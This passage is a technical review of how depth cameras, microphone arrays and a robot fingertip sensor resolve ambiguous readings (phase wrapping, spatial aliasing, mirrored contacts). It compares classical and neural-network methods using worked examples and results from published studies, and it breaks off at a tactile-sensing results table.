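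A lower frequency extends the range but increases the distance error from a given phase error. A phase error of one degree shifts the measured distance by 4 mm at 100 MHz and 42 mm at 10 MHz.

### Two frequencies, two lists

Many cameras therefore measure the same scene at two or more frequencies. At 80 MHz the unambiguous range is 1.875 m. Adding the 80 MHz signal to the 100 MHz one gives each distance up to 7.5 m a different pair of readings. The pairs repeat beyond that because 7.5 m holds exactly five cycles of the 100 MHz signal and four of the 80 MHz signal.

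A depth camera measures a surface 2.0 m away as 0.5 m away at 100 MHz and 0.125 m away at 80 MHz. Adding whole cycles to each reading gives two lists of candidate distances.

| Frequency | Reading | Distances that fit, up to 7.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MHz | 0.5 m | 0.5, 2.0, 3.5, 5.0, 6.5 m |
| 80 MHz | 0.125 m | 0.125, 2.0, 3.875, 5.75 m |

Only 2.0 m is in both lists. The next closest pairs, 0.5 m with 0.125 m and 3.5 m with 3.875 m, are each 0.375 m apart.

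Real readings contain errors, so no pair agrees exactly and the program picks the pair with the smallest gap. Suppose the 100 MHz reading is 0.1 m too short and the 80 MHz reading is 0.1 m too long. The true pair, 1.9 m and 2.1 m, then differs by 0.2 m, while the closest false pair, 0.4 m and 0.225 m, differs by only 0.175 m. The program therefore picks the false pair, and if it takes its final answer from the finer 100 MHz reading, it reports 0.4 m. If the errors have the opposite signs, it picks 3.6 m and 3.775 m and reports 3.6 m.

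The depth estimate jumps to the wrong cycle when the two readings' errors differ by more than 0.1875 m, half the distance between the false candidates. An error that shifts both readings equally doesn't affect the choice of cycle. If each reading has independent Gaussian noise, about 0.8% of pixels cross the threshold at a standard deviation of 5 cm, and about 18% at 10 cm.

The choice of frequencies determines how much noise the camera can tolerate. In an early experiment, *Multi-frequency Phase Unwrapping for Time-of-Flight Cameras* (Droeschel, Holz and Behnke, 2010) used 29 and 31 MHz, whose ranges of 5.17 m and 4.84 m differ by only 33 cm. A simple comparison of the two readings worked on a well-lit wall but failed at edges and on poorly reflecting surfaces, where the noise exceeded that difference.

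A 20 MHz signal covers the full 7.5 m by itself. When it is paired with 100 MHz, the program finds the right cycle as long as both phases are within 30° of the truth, compared with 20° for the pair of 100 and 80 MHz. But a 20 MHz reading adds little precision, and Su and colleagues point out that low frequencies are more affected by light that arrives by indirect routes.

### What drives the readings apart

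Noise is the simplest cause of these errors. The light returning from a surface falls with the square of the distance, so a wall twice as far away returns a quarter as much, and a dark wall at that distance returns even less. Photons also arrive at random, which matters more when there are few of them.

Motion causes errors because most cameras take their exposures one after another. The second Kinect takes nine, three at each of three frequencies. If a hand 0.8 m from a two-frequency camera covers a pixel during the 100 MHz exposures, then moves away before the 80 MHz ones to reveal a wall at 2.0 m, the readings are 0.8 m and 0.125 m. Among the distances consistent with each reading, the closest match is 3.8 m with 3.875 m, so the camera reports a surface at about 3.8 m, where there is nothing. These two distances differ by 7.5 cm, while the next best pair is 30 cm apart, so checking the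 margin between the pairs would not reveal the error.

The third cause is multipath interference, in which light reaches a pixel by several routes, such as directly from a wall and also via the floor. The waves from these routes have the same frequency, so they add up to a single wave of that frequency. The pixel therefore records exactly what it would record from one surface at some other distance. Guo, Frosio and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Tackling 3D ToF Artifacts Through Learning and the FLAT Dataset* that a camera with one frequency can neither detect nor correct this error. Using several frequencies makes the error detectable, because each frequency usually gives a different false distance.

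That disagreement can also make the camera choose the wrong cycle. Suppose the wall is again at 2.0 m, and indirect light 80% as strong as the direct light reaches the pixel by a path 1.5 m longer. At 100 MHz, the extra distance is exactly half a cycle, which weakens the signal but leaves the reading at 0.5 m. At 80 MHz, it is 0.4 of a cycle and moves the reading from 0.125 m to 0.40 m. The best match is now 0.5 m with 0.40 m, so the camera puts the wall at 0.5 m even without noise, and more exposures would give the same answer. If the indirect light were half as strong as the direct light, the camera would still find the right cycle, but the shift would use up nearly three quarters of its tolerance for noise.

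Guo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, without noise, a camera needs 2K + 1 frequencies to separate K paths, or five frequencies for two paths. *Multipath Interference Suppression in Indirect Time-of-Flight Imaging* (2025) tries to avoid this requirement by replacing the smooth wave with a pulse-like one and using a calibrated table of the camera's responses to look for a small number of surfaces that would together explain the reading.

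### Networks that count the lost cycles

A network can improve on the matching rule because it uses neighbouring pixels as well as one pair of readings. In one design, the network predicts only the number of missing cycles. The program then adds that many cycles to the measured phase, so the network cannot blur the fine detail the sensor recorded.

The most informative measurements of wrong-cycle errors come from a related technique, fringe projection. A projector casts stripes on an object, and a camera to one side records how the object's shape shifts them. The position within a stripe gives the fine depth, but the stripes all look alike, so the system also has to identify which stripe each point falls in. Usually it projects a second pattern, a single broad stripe covering the whole scene, as a rough guide.

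In *Temporal phase unwrapping using deep learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2019) derive how accurate the guide must be. With N narrow stripes and one broad one, the phase error must stay below π/(N + 1), which is 10.6° for 16 stripes and 2.8° for 64. They tested the standard rounding rule and a network on 200 pairs of phase images. As the number of stripes rose from 8 to 64, the rule's error rate rose from zero to 12.71% of pixels. The network got more than 95% of pixels right at every stripe count, and Yin and colleagues report that it reduced errors by almost a factor of ten. Most errors were in dark regions and along the edges of objects.

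In *Multimodal adaptive temporal phase unwrapping using deep learning and physical priors*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the number of stripes changes after training. They trained on patterns of 16 and 48 stripes and tested on 50 scenes with new objects. They gave a U-Net, a common network for labelling image pixels, only the phase images. Their own network also received the rough count from the standard rule. The table shows the share of pixels assigned to the wrong stripe at the stronger of two noise levels.

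| Number of stripes | Standard rule | U-Net | Network given the rough count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, used in training | 0.76% | 0.32% | 0.19% |
| 48, used in training | 4.75% | 1.68% | 0.68% |
| 24, new | 0.80% | 100% | 0.35% |
| 64, new | 5.45% | 100% | 0.90% |
| 80, new | 9.49% | 100% | 2.29% |
| 72, new, with another projector and camera | 6.62% | 100% | 1.28% |

The U-Net beat the rule on the patterns it had trained on and failed completely on the others. It failed even at 24 stripes, between the two training counts, so it had evidently not learned the general relation between the two phases. A random guess among 24 stripes would be right about 4% of the time, which suggests that the network's errors were systematic rather than random. The network with the rough count had an easier task because it only had to correct a count that was already right in most pixels.

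Liu and colleagues also tried two other ways of combining a pair of patterns, both more sensitive to noise. In the worst case, at 80 stripes, the standard rule was wrong in 22.9% of pixels and their network in 4.09%.

Time-of-flight cameras have far more cycles to count when they use very high frequencies. In *Centimeter-Wave Free-Space Time-of-Flight Imaging*, Baek, Walsh and colleagues (2021) built a system that modulates light at more than 10 billion cycles a second (10 GHz). One cycle then covers 1.5 cm, so a surface a metre away is 67 cycles away. The hardware works only in a narrow band around its set frequencies and cannot take a low-frequency exposure to guide the count. Baek and colleagues train a neural network on simulated scenes to classify the cycle count, using the fact that adjacent counts often occur together. Liu and colleagues instead train with squared error, which favours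 an average when two counts fit equally well. The 10 GHz system resolved depth differences below 30 micrometres at room-sized distances, but it had to scan the scene point by point.

### From raw exposures straight to depth

A conventional camera removes noise, finds the missing cycles and corrects for multipath in separate steps, so a wrong cycle chosen early affects every later step. In 2018, Su and colleagues replaced these steps with one network, ToFNet, which takes the raw exposures at 40 and 70 MHz and outputs a distance for every pixel.

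They had no large set of real recordings with known distances, so they simulated 100,000 images from five computer-generated scenes, varying the viewpoint and the objects' reflectivity. They tested the network on 9,400 simulated images and compared it with a conventional method that reduces noise and then looks up the distance that best fits both phases. The table shows the average error, grouped by how much indirect light reached the pixel.

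| Indirect light | Lookup method | ToFNet |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.1 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Average | 10.2 cm | 2.8 cm |
| Strong | 150.0 cm | 10.7 cm |
| All pixels | 34.7 cm | 2.9 cm |

The lookup method was more than twice as accurate as the network where there was little indirect light. Elsewhere it was much less accurate than the network, probably in large part because of wrong cycles. Su and colleagues did not report how many pixels had the wrong cycle, but for 40 and 70 MHz the nearest false match is about 4 m from the true distance, so wrong cycles in 9% of pixels would be enough to produce an average error of 35 cm.

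Another comparison supports using raw exposures. Su and colleagues' network had an error of 2.9 cm with raw exposures, 5.5 cm when trained on phases instead, and 6.4 cm when given distances that a conventional program had already unwrapped. They could judge the results on real scenes only by eye because they had no true distances to compare with.

Guo and colleagues also feed raw exposures to their networks, but the networks output cleaned-up exposures, which the usual formula then converts to distance. When they tried networks that output distance directly, as ToFNet does, the errors were consistently larger. They attribute this to such networks having to learn the relation between exposures and distance from examples, although it is already known from physics. Keeping the formula also lets the camera estimate its uncertainty and blank out unreliable pixels.

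Training needs care near the ends of the range. A 100 MHz camera has a range of 1.5 m, so readings of 0.05 m and 1.45 m are only 0.10 m apart because the cycle wraps round. An ordinary error measure counts the difference as 1.40 m and pushes the prediction in the wrong direction. *Weakly-Supervised Optical Flow Estimation for Time-of-Flight* (2022), which corrects for movement between exposures, shifts the prediction by one full range in either direction and keeps the version closest to the label. This removes the false penalty, but it also treats predictions a whole cycle apart as equal, so it cannot teach the network which cycle is right.

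### Brightness, neighbours and viewpoints

A time-of-flight camera also produces a greyscale image, because its exposures record how much light came back as well as how late it was. Brightness can roughly indicate whether a depth reading is missing a cycle. A surface at 2.0 m returns one sixteenth as much light as the same surface at 0.5 m, so if a very dim pixel reads 0.5 m, the surface is probably further away.

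Brightness alone does not determine distance, because it also depends on how reflective the surface is, which is not known in advance. A black object 0.5 m away that reflects 5% of the light looks as bright as a white object 2.0 m away that reflects 80%. Droeschel and colleagues found that comparing brightness with distance to discard wrapped readings was unreliable in natural scenes, particularly with highly reflective objects.

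Su and colleagues use the greyscale image more cautiously. During training, they penalize abrupt changes in depth, but reduce the penalty where the greyscale image has an edge. The image suggests where objects begin and end, but doesn't determine how far away they are. Even this can mislead, because a painted line on a flat wall is an edge in brightness but not in depth.

Neighbouring pixels also help because most surfaces are continuous. If a floor appears to drop from 5 m to zero between adjacent pixels, the camera has probably lost a cycle. But a doorway at 1.0 m and a wall behind it at 2.5 m both read 1.0 m at 100 MHz, so the boundary between them disappears. If everything in view lies beyond the first cycle, there may also be no jump to detect. Droeschel and colleagues therefore combined the assumption of continuity with the difference between two frequencies, taking the median over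 nearby pixels to reduce noise. Their program recovered a scene with a steep change in depth that continuity alone could not resolve.

A second viewpoint provides evidence that does not depend on such assumptions. *Depth Fields* (2015) takes images from several positions at a single frequency and estimates a rough distance from how far objects appear to shift between images. This estimate identifies the cycle. The method requires a calibration step that its developers had not automated.

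### The price of another frequency

Adding frequencies removes false candidates, but a depth camera that takes exposures one after another needs more time for them. Microphone arrays don't need this extra time when a sound contains many frequencies at once. The camera can shorten each exposure to keep the total time constant, but it then collects less light and its readings become noisier. If it keeps the exposures the same length, objects have more time to move during the measurement.

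Yin and colleagues compared the standard rule with a neural network on a ceramic plate moving at 1.25 cm a second. The rule could not reliably unwrap the fine stripes using one broad stripe. Adding an intermediate pattern of eight stripes made it more reliable, but raised the number of projected images from six to nine and made the errors from motion worse. The network needed only the original six images and reconstructed the plate better than either version of the rule. However, when Liu and colleagues rotated objects, their network worked well at 2 turns a minute, but at 40 both it and the standard methods made many errors at the edges.

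Guo and colleagues tried to align the exposures before calculating distance, using a network that estimates how far each part of the image has moved and shifts the exposures to match. On simulated moving scenes, the share of pixels that passed the camera's reliability check rose from 93.56% to 95.50%, mainly at the boundaries of moving objects. The check also rejects pixels for reasons other than wrong cycles, so this rise doesn't directly measure how many cycle errors the network fixed. The network could not restore background that the moving object had hidden in some of the exposures.

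Very high frequencies make motion harder to tolerate. Guo and colleagues simulated an existing method that reduces multipath errors by using 1,063 and 1,034 MHz, frequencies at which one cycle covers only about 14 cm. The method was the most accurate on still scenes, but an average movement of ten pixels between the first and last exposures made its depth map unreliable.

### Learned modulation and long range

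*Learnable Burst-Encodable Time-of-Flight Imaging for High-Fidelity Long-Distance Depth Sensing* (Bao, Fang et al., 2025) changes the light signal so that a single frequency can cover a long range. The laser emits short pulses with long waits between them. After a chosen delay, the sensor opens for a brief window and measures when in that window the pulse arrives. The wait between pulses sets the unambiguous range and the length of the window sets the precision, so extending the range no longer reduces precision.

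The prototype's laser fires 200,000 times a second, so the next alias is 750 m away. The window lasts 50 nanoseconds and covers 7.5 m of depth. Light from surfaces outside that slice arrives while the sensor is closed, so they disappear from the image instead of appearing at a false distance. The camera has to take more measurements with other delays to capture the rest of the scene, and higher precision requires a narrower slice.

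Bao and colleagues also trained the sensor's on-off pattern during the window, together with the network that turns the readings into depth. In simulations at 90 to 93 m with the weakest signal, the average error was 3.0 cm with the learned pattern, 4.4 cm with a simple square pattern, and 5.7 cm for a two-frequency system with Su and colleagues' network. These averages are small compared with a typical cycle, so they reflect precision more than how often each method picks the wrong cycle. The simulated scenes came from indoor images, and the one outdoor test, at about 23 m, produced a depth map but no error figures.

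In *Neural Single-Shot GHz FMCW Correlation Imaging*, Pan, Walsh and colleagues replace the two frequencies of Baek and colleagues' system with one signal whose frequency rises steadily. By the time an echo returns, the outgoing signal has moved to a higher frequency, and the difference grows with distance. That difference does not wrap with each cycle of the light, but it measures distance only coarsely. Their hardware can vary the frequency by only 20 MHz, for which they calculate a resolution of about 12.5 m, while one cycle at their operating frequency of 7.15 GHz covers 2.1 cm.

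They trained a network to close this gap using seven sets of measurements, taken in 1 mm steps up to 1.5 m, and tested it on an eighth. The mean squared error in the number of cycles was 0.86, so the typical error was nearly one cycle. A second stage uses the phase differences between neighbouring pixels to refine the result. The approach halves the capture time, but the test set came from the same apparatus as the training data, so the experiment gives little evidence of how the network would perform with other equipment.

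### A physical alias or a learned guess

With one steady frequency and one viewpoint, only brightness and the shapes in the image provide information about the missing cycle. A network that predicts the cycle therefore has to rely on what scenes usually look like. Bao and colleagues criticize single-frequency methods in general for this, because assumptions about the scene don't remove the ambiguity in the signal. Such a network may be right most of the time in ordinary rooms, but in a room with unusual materials or proportions it can replace a physical alias with a wrong guess that looks more plausible.

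The case against learning is weaker with two frequencies, because the readings contain the answer and neighbouring pixels can help separate it from noise. But the U-Net's collapse on new stripe patterns shows that a network can have enough information and still rely on regularities specific to its training set. ToFNet carries a related risk. Su and colleagues report that it estimates depth from the surrounding area where the signal is saturated or too weak. They regard this as more stable than the failures of conventional methods, which is probably true for a smooth wall, but the area around a thin pole in front of that wall would give the wrong distance.

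Keeping the picture the same while changing the distance can show what a network relies on. VisionSIM makes such tests easier because it renders a scene once and then applies the sensor physics separately, so a researcher can replay the scene at different modulation frequencies. A network that has learned the physics should follow the change in the readings, while one that recognizes familiar scenes may not.

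The form of the output also affects how easily a user can catch a mistake. A network that outputs distance directly can be wrong by any amount. If a network predicts only the number of cycles, its answer is always one of the distances that fit the measured phase, and any large error is close to a whole number of cycles. A program can compare that answer with the measurement at the second frequency and leave the pixel blank if they disagree, although this check would miss the error on the moving hand.

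## Microphone arrays that hear a sound from the wrong direction

Hearing aids, smart speakers and conference phones often have two or more microphones. A sound reaches the nearer microphone first, and the delay indicates its direction. Within a narrow band of frequencies, the delay appears as a phase difference. Like the phase in a depth camera, this difference doesn't include whole cycles, so at high frequencies several directions can produce the same phase difference, an ambiguity engineers call spatial aliasing.

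### From a phase difference to a direction

Suppose two microphones are a distance d apart, and measure angles from straight ahead, so that 90° is in line with both microphones. Sound from a distant source at angle θ travels d sin θ further to one microphone than to the other. At frequency f, the extra distance makes the later signal lag, in radians, by

Δφ = 2πfd sin θ / c

where c is the speed of sound, about 343 m/s. With microphones 10 cm apart and a source at 30°, the extra distance is 5 cm. At 1 kHz the wavelength is 34.3 cm, so the lag is 52°, and no other angle in front of the microphones produces it.

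The extra distance a sound travels to reach the farther of two microphones can never exceed the spacing between them, d. If d is less than half a wavelength, the lag between the two signals stays within half a cycle in either direction, and each lag fits only one angle. *An Analysis of Joint Nonlinear Spatial Filtering for Spatial Aliasing Reduction* (Mannanova, Kienegger and Gerkmann, 2025) gives this limit as a frequency, c/(2d), where c is the speed of sound. For a spacing of 10 cm, the limit is 1,715 Hz.

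Just above the limit, only sounds nearly in line with the microphones have an alias, which appears on the opposite side. The source at 30° has an alias from about 2,290 Hz upward, and a source straight ahead has one from 3,430 Hz. At 3 kHz the wavelength is 11.4 cm, so the 30° source's extra distance of 5 cm gives the same phase difference as 5 − 11.4 = −6.4 cm, the extra distance for a sound from about −40°. At 4 kHz the wavelength is 8.6 cm and the alias moves to about −21°.

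A pair of microphones has another alias that changing the spacing can't remove. A sound behind the pair, at the mirror image of the true angle, produces the same delay at every frequency. Mannanova and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by placing all their simulated speakers on one side of the array.

### Aliases that move with frequency

The alias changes direction between 3 and 4 kHz while the true direction stays the same, so a program can score each direction at both frequencies and average the scores. In the table, the score is the cosine of the mismatch between the measured phase difference and the one that the direction would produce, so a perfect fit scores 1.

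| Direction | Score at 3 kHz | Score at 4 kHz | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° (true) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −40° | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| −21° | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| −27° | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The best false candidate is now −27°, which lies between the two aliases and fits neither frequency well. Adding a third frequency, 5 kHz, lowers the best false candidate's score to 0.37. Depth cameras with two frequencies use the same principle.

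Mannanova and colleagues describe several older methods that combine frequencies to rule out false directions. Some compare two well-separated frequencies and keep the direction that fits both. Others start with low frequencies, which have no aliases but give only a coarse direction, and use that estimate to choose among the candidates at higher frequencies.

A pure tone has only one frequency, so a longer recording doesn't resolve the ambiguity. At 3 kHz, the directions 30° and −40° both score 1 even after an hour. A second tone helps only if its aliases fall elsewhere. A 6 kHz tone doesn't help, because one of the 30° source's two aliases at that frequency is also at −40°. The abrupt start of a tone can help because it briefly contains many frequencies. Turning the microphones can also help. If they rotate 10° towards the source, the true direction stays at 30° in the room, while the 3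 kHz alias moves from −40° to −43°. Guzik, Cengarle and Arteaga (2025) list rotating arrays among the earlier remedies in *Deep learning based spatial aliasing reduction in beamforming for audio capture*. A camera might also identify the true direction, although models that combine sound and vision can attribute a sound to the wrong visible object.

### Filters that process all frequencies together

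Most learned systems for microphone arrays output sound rather than an angle. They replace or correct a beamformer, a program that delays and weights the microphone signals so that sound from a chosen direction adds up and other sound partly cancels. At a frequency where a second direction produces the same phases as the chosen one, sound from that direction also adds up, and the listener hears an unwanted voice as if it came from the target. On a plot of the beamformer's sensitivity by direction, the second direction appears as a false lobe.

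A traditional beamformer processes each frequency separately, so it cannot use the fact that the alias changes direction with frequency. *Insights Into Deep Non-linear Filters for Improved Multi-channel Speech Enhancement* (Tesch and Gerkmann, 2022) describes a network that can. Their program cuts the recording into 32 ms frames and splits each frame into frequency bands. For each band, it stores two numbers per microphone that together encode strength and phase. One recurrent layer processes the bands of a frame in sequence, so it can relate phase differences at low and high frequencies. A second layer processes each band over time. The network outputs a mask with one complex number for each band and frame, and the program multiplies one microphone's signal by this mask.

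Tesch and Gerkmann tested this design on a speaker surrounded by five others, recorded with three simulated microphones. The full network raised the speech quality score, which runs from one to five, by 1.43 points. A version in which both layers processed the sound across frequencies raised it by 1.15 points, and one in which both layers processed it across time raised it by 0.74. The versions that processed sound across frequencies also suppressed sound from other directions more sharply. The experiment did not measure aliasing separately, so part of the benefit may have come from recognizing speech.

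### How much aliasing the filters remove

Guzik and colleagues published the first of three experiments in May 2025. They kept the conventional beamformer and trained a U-Net to correct its output. This is the same type of network that failed on new stripe patterns in fringe projection. The simulated array had two pairs of microphones arranged in a cross. The microphones in each pair were either 3 cm apart, which puts the aliasing limit at 5.7 kHz, or a random distance between 1 and 10 cm apart. The sounds were speech, music, noise and environmental recordings, with one to four sources at a time and no echoes.

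In one test, the beamformer imitated two cardioid microphones, one facing left and one facing right. A cardioid microphone is most sensitive in front and insensitive behind. Guzik and colleagues used a signal-to-noise ratio to measure how closely the output matched an alias-free target. At a fixed spacing, the network raised this ratio from 10.8 to 30.3 decibels (dB), which reduced the error's power to about a ninetieth. When the spacing varied, the ratio started at 7.8 dB. A version of the network that corrected each beam separately raised it to 15.4 dB, and a version that could combine the two beams raised it to 20.2 dB.

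Seventeen expert listeners then compared the results with the alias-free target on a 100-point scale. The uncorrected sound scored 46 points below the target for accuracy of apparent direction, while both versions of the network scored within 3 points of it. The uncorrected sound scored 32 points below the target for tone colour. The version that corrected each beam separately was indistinguishable from the target in tone colour, but the version that combined the beams scored 9 points lower on average, mainly because it scored 53 points lower on one music recording.

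In September, Mannanova and colleagues replaced the beamformer altogether with a joint filter, a version of Tesch and Gerkmann's network that also receives the target's direction. They simulated two microphones either 1 cm apart, as in a hearing aid on one ear, or 17 cm apart, as in a pair of hearing aids, and ignored the effect of the head. Aliasing can occur above about 17 kHz with the 1 cm spacing and above about 1 kHz with the 17 cm spacing. The recordings contained frequencies up to 8 kHz, with two people at least 30° apart speaking at once in rooms with echoes.

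The main baseline was the MVDR beamformer, which minimizes the total output while leaving sound from the target direction unchanged. It received the target's true direction and ideal information about the noise. A second baseline added a neural filter that cleaned up the beamformer's output without access to the separate microphone signals. The table shows the improvement in the ratio of wanted signal to distortion.

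| Method | Microphones 1 cm apart | Microphones 17 cm apart |
|---|---|---|
| MVDR beamformer | 3.6 dB | 3.2 dB |
| MVDR with neural clean-up | 5.9 dB | 7.3 dB |
| Joint filter | 11.1 dB | 10.9 dB |

The joint filter clearly did best, but these scores are a poor measure of aliasing. At the wider spacing, the plain beamformer lost only 0.4 dB, which is within the margin of error, and the version with neural clean-up improved. Mannanova and colleagues got better evidence by playing white noise from every direction in a simulated room without echoes. With the microphones 17 cm apart, the beamformer had strong false lobes above 1 kHz. The joint filter's lobes had similar shapes but were much weaker, so it reduced the aliasing without eliminating it.

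In *Neural Directional Filtering Using a Compact Microphone Array* (November 2025), Huang, Chetupalli and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate a directional microphone. Their array had three microphones on a circle and one at its centre. The training and test speech came from different collections, and each test recording had two people talking at once. For a cardioid pattern, a circle 3 cm across and no echoes, the network reached a signal-to-distortion ratio of 27.7 dB, compared with 6.3 and 10.3 dB for two conventional beamformers and 19.8 dB for a filter that computes the desired volume from the direction of each sound.

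That last filter received the true directions, so aliasing did not cause its deficit. The array was also small for a test of aliasing. Huang and colleagues report that aliasing begins at 5.6 kHz for a circular array 6 cm across, which suggests about 11 kHz for one half that size, but the recordings stop at 8 kHz. They still attribute some of one beamformer's errors on the smaller array to aliasing.

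In a follow-up, *Dual-Microphone Steerable High-Order Neural Differential Beamformer*, Huang and Habets (2026) used only two microphones, 3 cm apart. At that spacing, spatial aliasing can occur above 5.7 kHz, which is within the range of the recordings. They report 25.9 dB for their network and −1.0 dB for a classical beamformer, which also amplified low-frequency noise. They found no aliasing in the network's beam pattern, but claim this only for the broadband speech they tested.

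### Removing most of the spectrum

Huang and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows when the network fails. They used the 6 cm array and a network trained on ordinary speech, and filtered the test recordings to leave only certain 500 Hz-wide bands.

The network produced the correct cardioid pattern for a band around 1 kHz, but for a band around 7 kHz the pattern had a deformed main lobe and signs of aliasing. Adding all frequencies below 5.6 kHz to the input corrected the pattern at 7 kHz, while adding only the 1 kHz band did not remove the aliasing.

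The last result is surprising because the 1 kHz band should have been enough to reject the alias. At 7 kHz, an alias changes the relative path to at least one microphone by a whole wavelength. At 1 kHz, the same change is a seventh of a cycle, or 51°. The sensor noise was 30 dB below the sound and would normally cause a much smaller phase error. The network apparently did not use the information available in this band. Its training data included no speech with such gaps, and the presence of two talkers made the comparison harder.

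### Spectral character or geometry

Huang and colleagues propose the spectral character of the source and geometry as explanations for the network's success with broadband speech. The frequencies in a voice tend to rise and fall together, so a network that has located the low frequencies can assign the matching high frequencies to the same direction. Programs that separate voices recorded with a single microphone use similar regularities. Geometry could help because the aliases move with frequency while the true direction stays fixed, so the network may have learned something like the averaging in the first table.

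Both mechanisms are hypotheses, and the robustness above the aliasing limit is an empirical finding with no theoretical guarantee. Both may contribute, and their balance affects where the network would fail. A network that relies on spectral character might misplace unfamiliar sounds, while one that relies on geometry should handle any sound that contains enough frequencies.

The existing tests give only partial answers. White noise has none of the harmonics or rhythms of speech, so the weak false lobes in Mannanova and colleagues' test are evidence for the geometric explanation, at least for their network. Huang and colleagues found that their network's pattern stayed roughly the same for everyday noises, but their comparison was with speech recorded on the 3 cm array. If they used that array for the noises too, the test probably included little or no aliasing.

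Testing with pairs of steady tones, which don't sound like a voice, would isolate the geometric explanation. In the two-microphone example, tones at 3 and 4 kHz from 30° have no alias in common, but tones at 3 and 6 kHz share the one at −40°. A network that uses geometry should locate the first pair correctly and give an uncertain estimate for the second. If it fails on both, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may do poorly on any sounds so unlike its training set.

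Two talkers at 30° and −40° would test whether the network uses spectral character. Around 3 kHz they produce the same phase difference, and the other frequencies show only that there is a talker in each direction. To assign a burst of sound at 3 kHz to the right talker, the network has to match it with the rest of that talker's voice. If it separates the talkers as well at 3 kHz as at 4 kHz, where their phases differ, it is using spectral character.

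Tesch and Gerkmann took a third approach, shuffling the order of the bands and frames inside the network while labelling each band with its frequency. This hides the relations between neighbouring bands and moments but keeps the phases that geometry requires. The gain in speech quality fell from 1.43 to 0.87 points. Repeating the comparison on false lobes above the aliasing limit would show how much of the protection depends on fine spectral detail.

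### Closer or irregular spacing

The simplest remedy is to place the microphones closer together. A spacing of 2.1 cm avoids aliasing up to 8 kHz, which covers most of the energy in speech. However, the same phase error then causes a larger error in direction. For a 1 kHz sound from straight ahead, a phase error of 5° shifts the estimate by about 3° when the microphones are 10 cm apart, and by 28° when they are 1 cm apart.

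Learned methods also lose precision when the array is small compared with the wavelength. In *Phased Microphone Array for Sound Source Localization with Deep Learning*, Ma and Liu (2018) trained a network to locate three sounds on a grid 2 m away, using 30 simulated microphones in an array 35 cm wide. The network's accuracy was 98% at 8 kHz, 83% at 5 kHz and 60% at 3 kHz. Many of the errors at 3 kHz involved sources next to each other on the grid.

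Huang and colleagues varied the diameter of their array and found drawbacks to both small and large sizes. With little sensor noise, the score rose from 27.7 dB at 3 cm to 30.4 dB at 9 cm. When they raised the noise to 10 dB below the sound, the 9 cm array lost its correct pattern at high frequencies, and the 3 cm array amplified some low frequencies by up to 3.5 dB.

An array's precision depends mainly on its total width, while its risk of aliasing depends mainly on the gaps between microphones. *Resolution-Aliasing Trade-off in Near-Field Localisation* (2026) confirms for antennas that widening the gaps without changing the total width increases the risk of aliasing but leaves the resolution unchanged. A designer can therefore get high precision and reduce the risk of aliasing by filling a wide array with closely spaced microphones. For example, an array 12 cm wide with gaps of 2 cm needs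 seven microphones.

Irregular spacing needs fewer microphones than even spacing to span the same width with the same smallest gap. Four microphones at 0, 2, 8 and 12 cm span 12 cm, and the distances between pairs include every multiple of 2 cm from 2 to 12 cm. The close pair limits aliasing, and the distant pairs provide precision. *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback* (2026) uses this principle for four Wi-Fi antennas, which doubles the width of the array without increasing the smallest gap.

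In larger arrays, irregular spacing prevents the false directions from lining up. Mordret and Grushin (2024) point out in *Beating the aliasing limit with aperiodic monotile arrays* that the usual sampling limit applies only to regular spacing. They calculated the response of 14 earthquake sensors placed at the corners of a tile whose shape can cover a plane without repeating. This layout stays free of strong false peaks up to twice the spatial frequency at which a square grid with the same smallest gap between sensors has its first alias.

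According to *Modern Antennas and Microwave Circuits* (2019), an irregular layout spreads the energy from the false lobes over all directions, which raises the average background. With 1,000 randomly placed elements, the background is 30 dB below the main beam, but it rises as the number of elements falls. By the same proportion, the background for ten microphones is only 10 dB below the main beam, so a loud sound from another direction could still mask a quiet target.

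A network can also estimate what additional microphones would have recorded. *Physics-Informed Generative Solver* (2026) reconstructed a denser virtual array from seven real microphones, which lowered the strongest interference in one part of the direction map by 3.89 dB. The added readings come from learned patterns and the physics of sound, so they may be wrong for a sound field unlike those in the training set.

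## A robot fingertip that needs more than one answer

The wavelength determines where a depth camera's or microphone array's false answers lie, but touch has aliases that involve no wave. A soft fingertip measures only how its own skin deforms, and contacts at different places or angles can deform it in the same way. In 2021, Lloyd and colleagues at the University of Bristol examined which contacts a widely used tactile sensor confuses and what changes when a network can return several answers.

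### A rubber fingertip and nine ridges

The sensor, called the TacTip, has a gel-filled rubber dome with 127 small pins on its inner surface, about 3 mm apart. When the rubber presses against something, the pins move and a camera inside records them. A program converts the picture into 254 numbers, two for each pin, that describe how far each pin moved.

A robot arm held the tip about 1 mm above a 3D-printed shape and pushed it down 5 mm. The nine shapes ranged from a sharp ridge to a flat surface. The arm tapped each one 1,000 times, at random positions up to 15 mm to either side and random angles up to 90° either way. The team used these 9,000 taps for training and collected another 9,000 for testing. A model had to estimate the ridge's position, angle or curvature from the 254 numbers.

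### Where the readings coincide

The flat surface feels the same everywhere, so its readings contain no information about position. When the tip comes down more than 10 mm to one side of any of the four sharpest ridges, it touches little or nothing, so a miss on the left gives the same reading as a miss on the right. Such a tap doesn't reveal the ridge's angle or curvature either.

Rotation creates another alias. The pins move in much the same way whether the tip makes a quarter turn one way and meets a ridge with its left side, or makes a quarter turn the other way and meets the ridge with its right side. The sharpest curves are also ambiguous, because the rubber cannot bend tightly enough to follow the edge.

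To find out how much these cases mattered, Lloyd and colleagues made a second version of the data. For position and angle, they left out the flat surface and every tap more than 10 mm off centre, which is about four taps in ten.

### One answer per tap

They first tried two standard methods that return a single answer. A Gaussian process compares a new reading with stored ones and blends the labels of the most similar. An ordinary neural network, trained to minimize squared error, passes the 254 numbers through several layers and outputs one number. The table shows root-mean-square errors for position and angle, with the mixture density network included for comparison.

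| Model | No ambiguous taps | Ambiguous taps in training and testing | Ambiguous taps in training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.81 mm / 8.4° | 4.39 mm / 21.3° | 0.77 mm / 8.6° |
| Neural network | 0.56 mm / 3.1° | 3.51 mm / 9.2° | 0.54 mm / 1.4° |
| Mixture density network | 0.51 mm / 1.3° | 5.06 mm / 15.7° | 0.45 mm / 1.5° |

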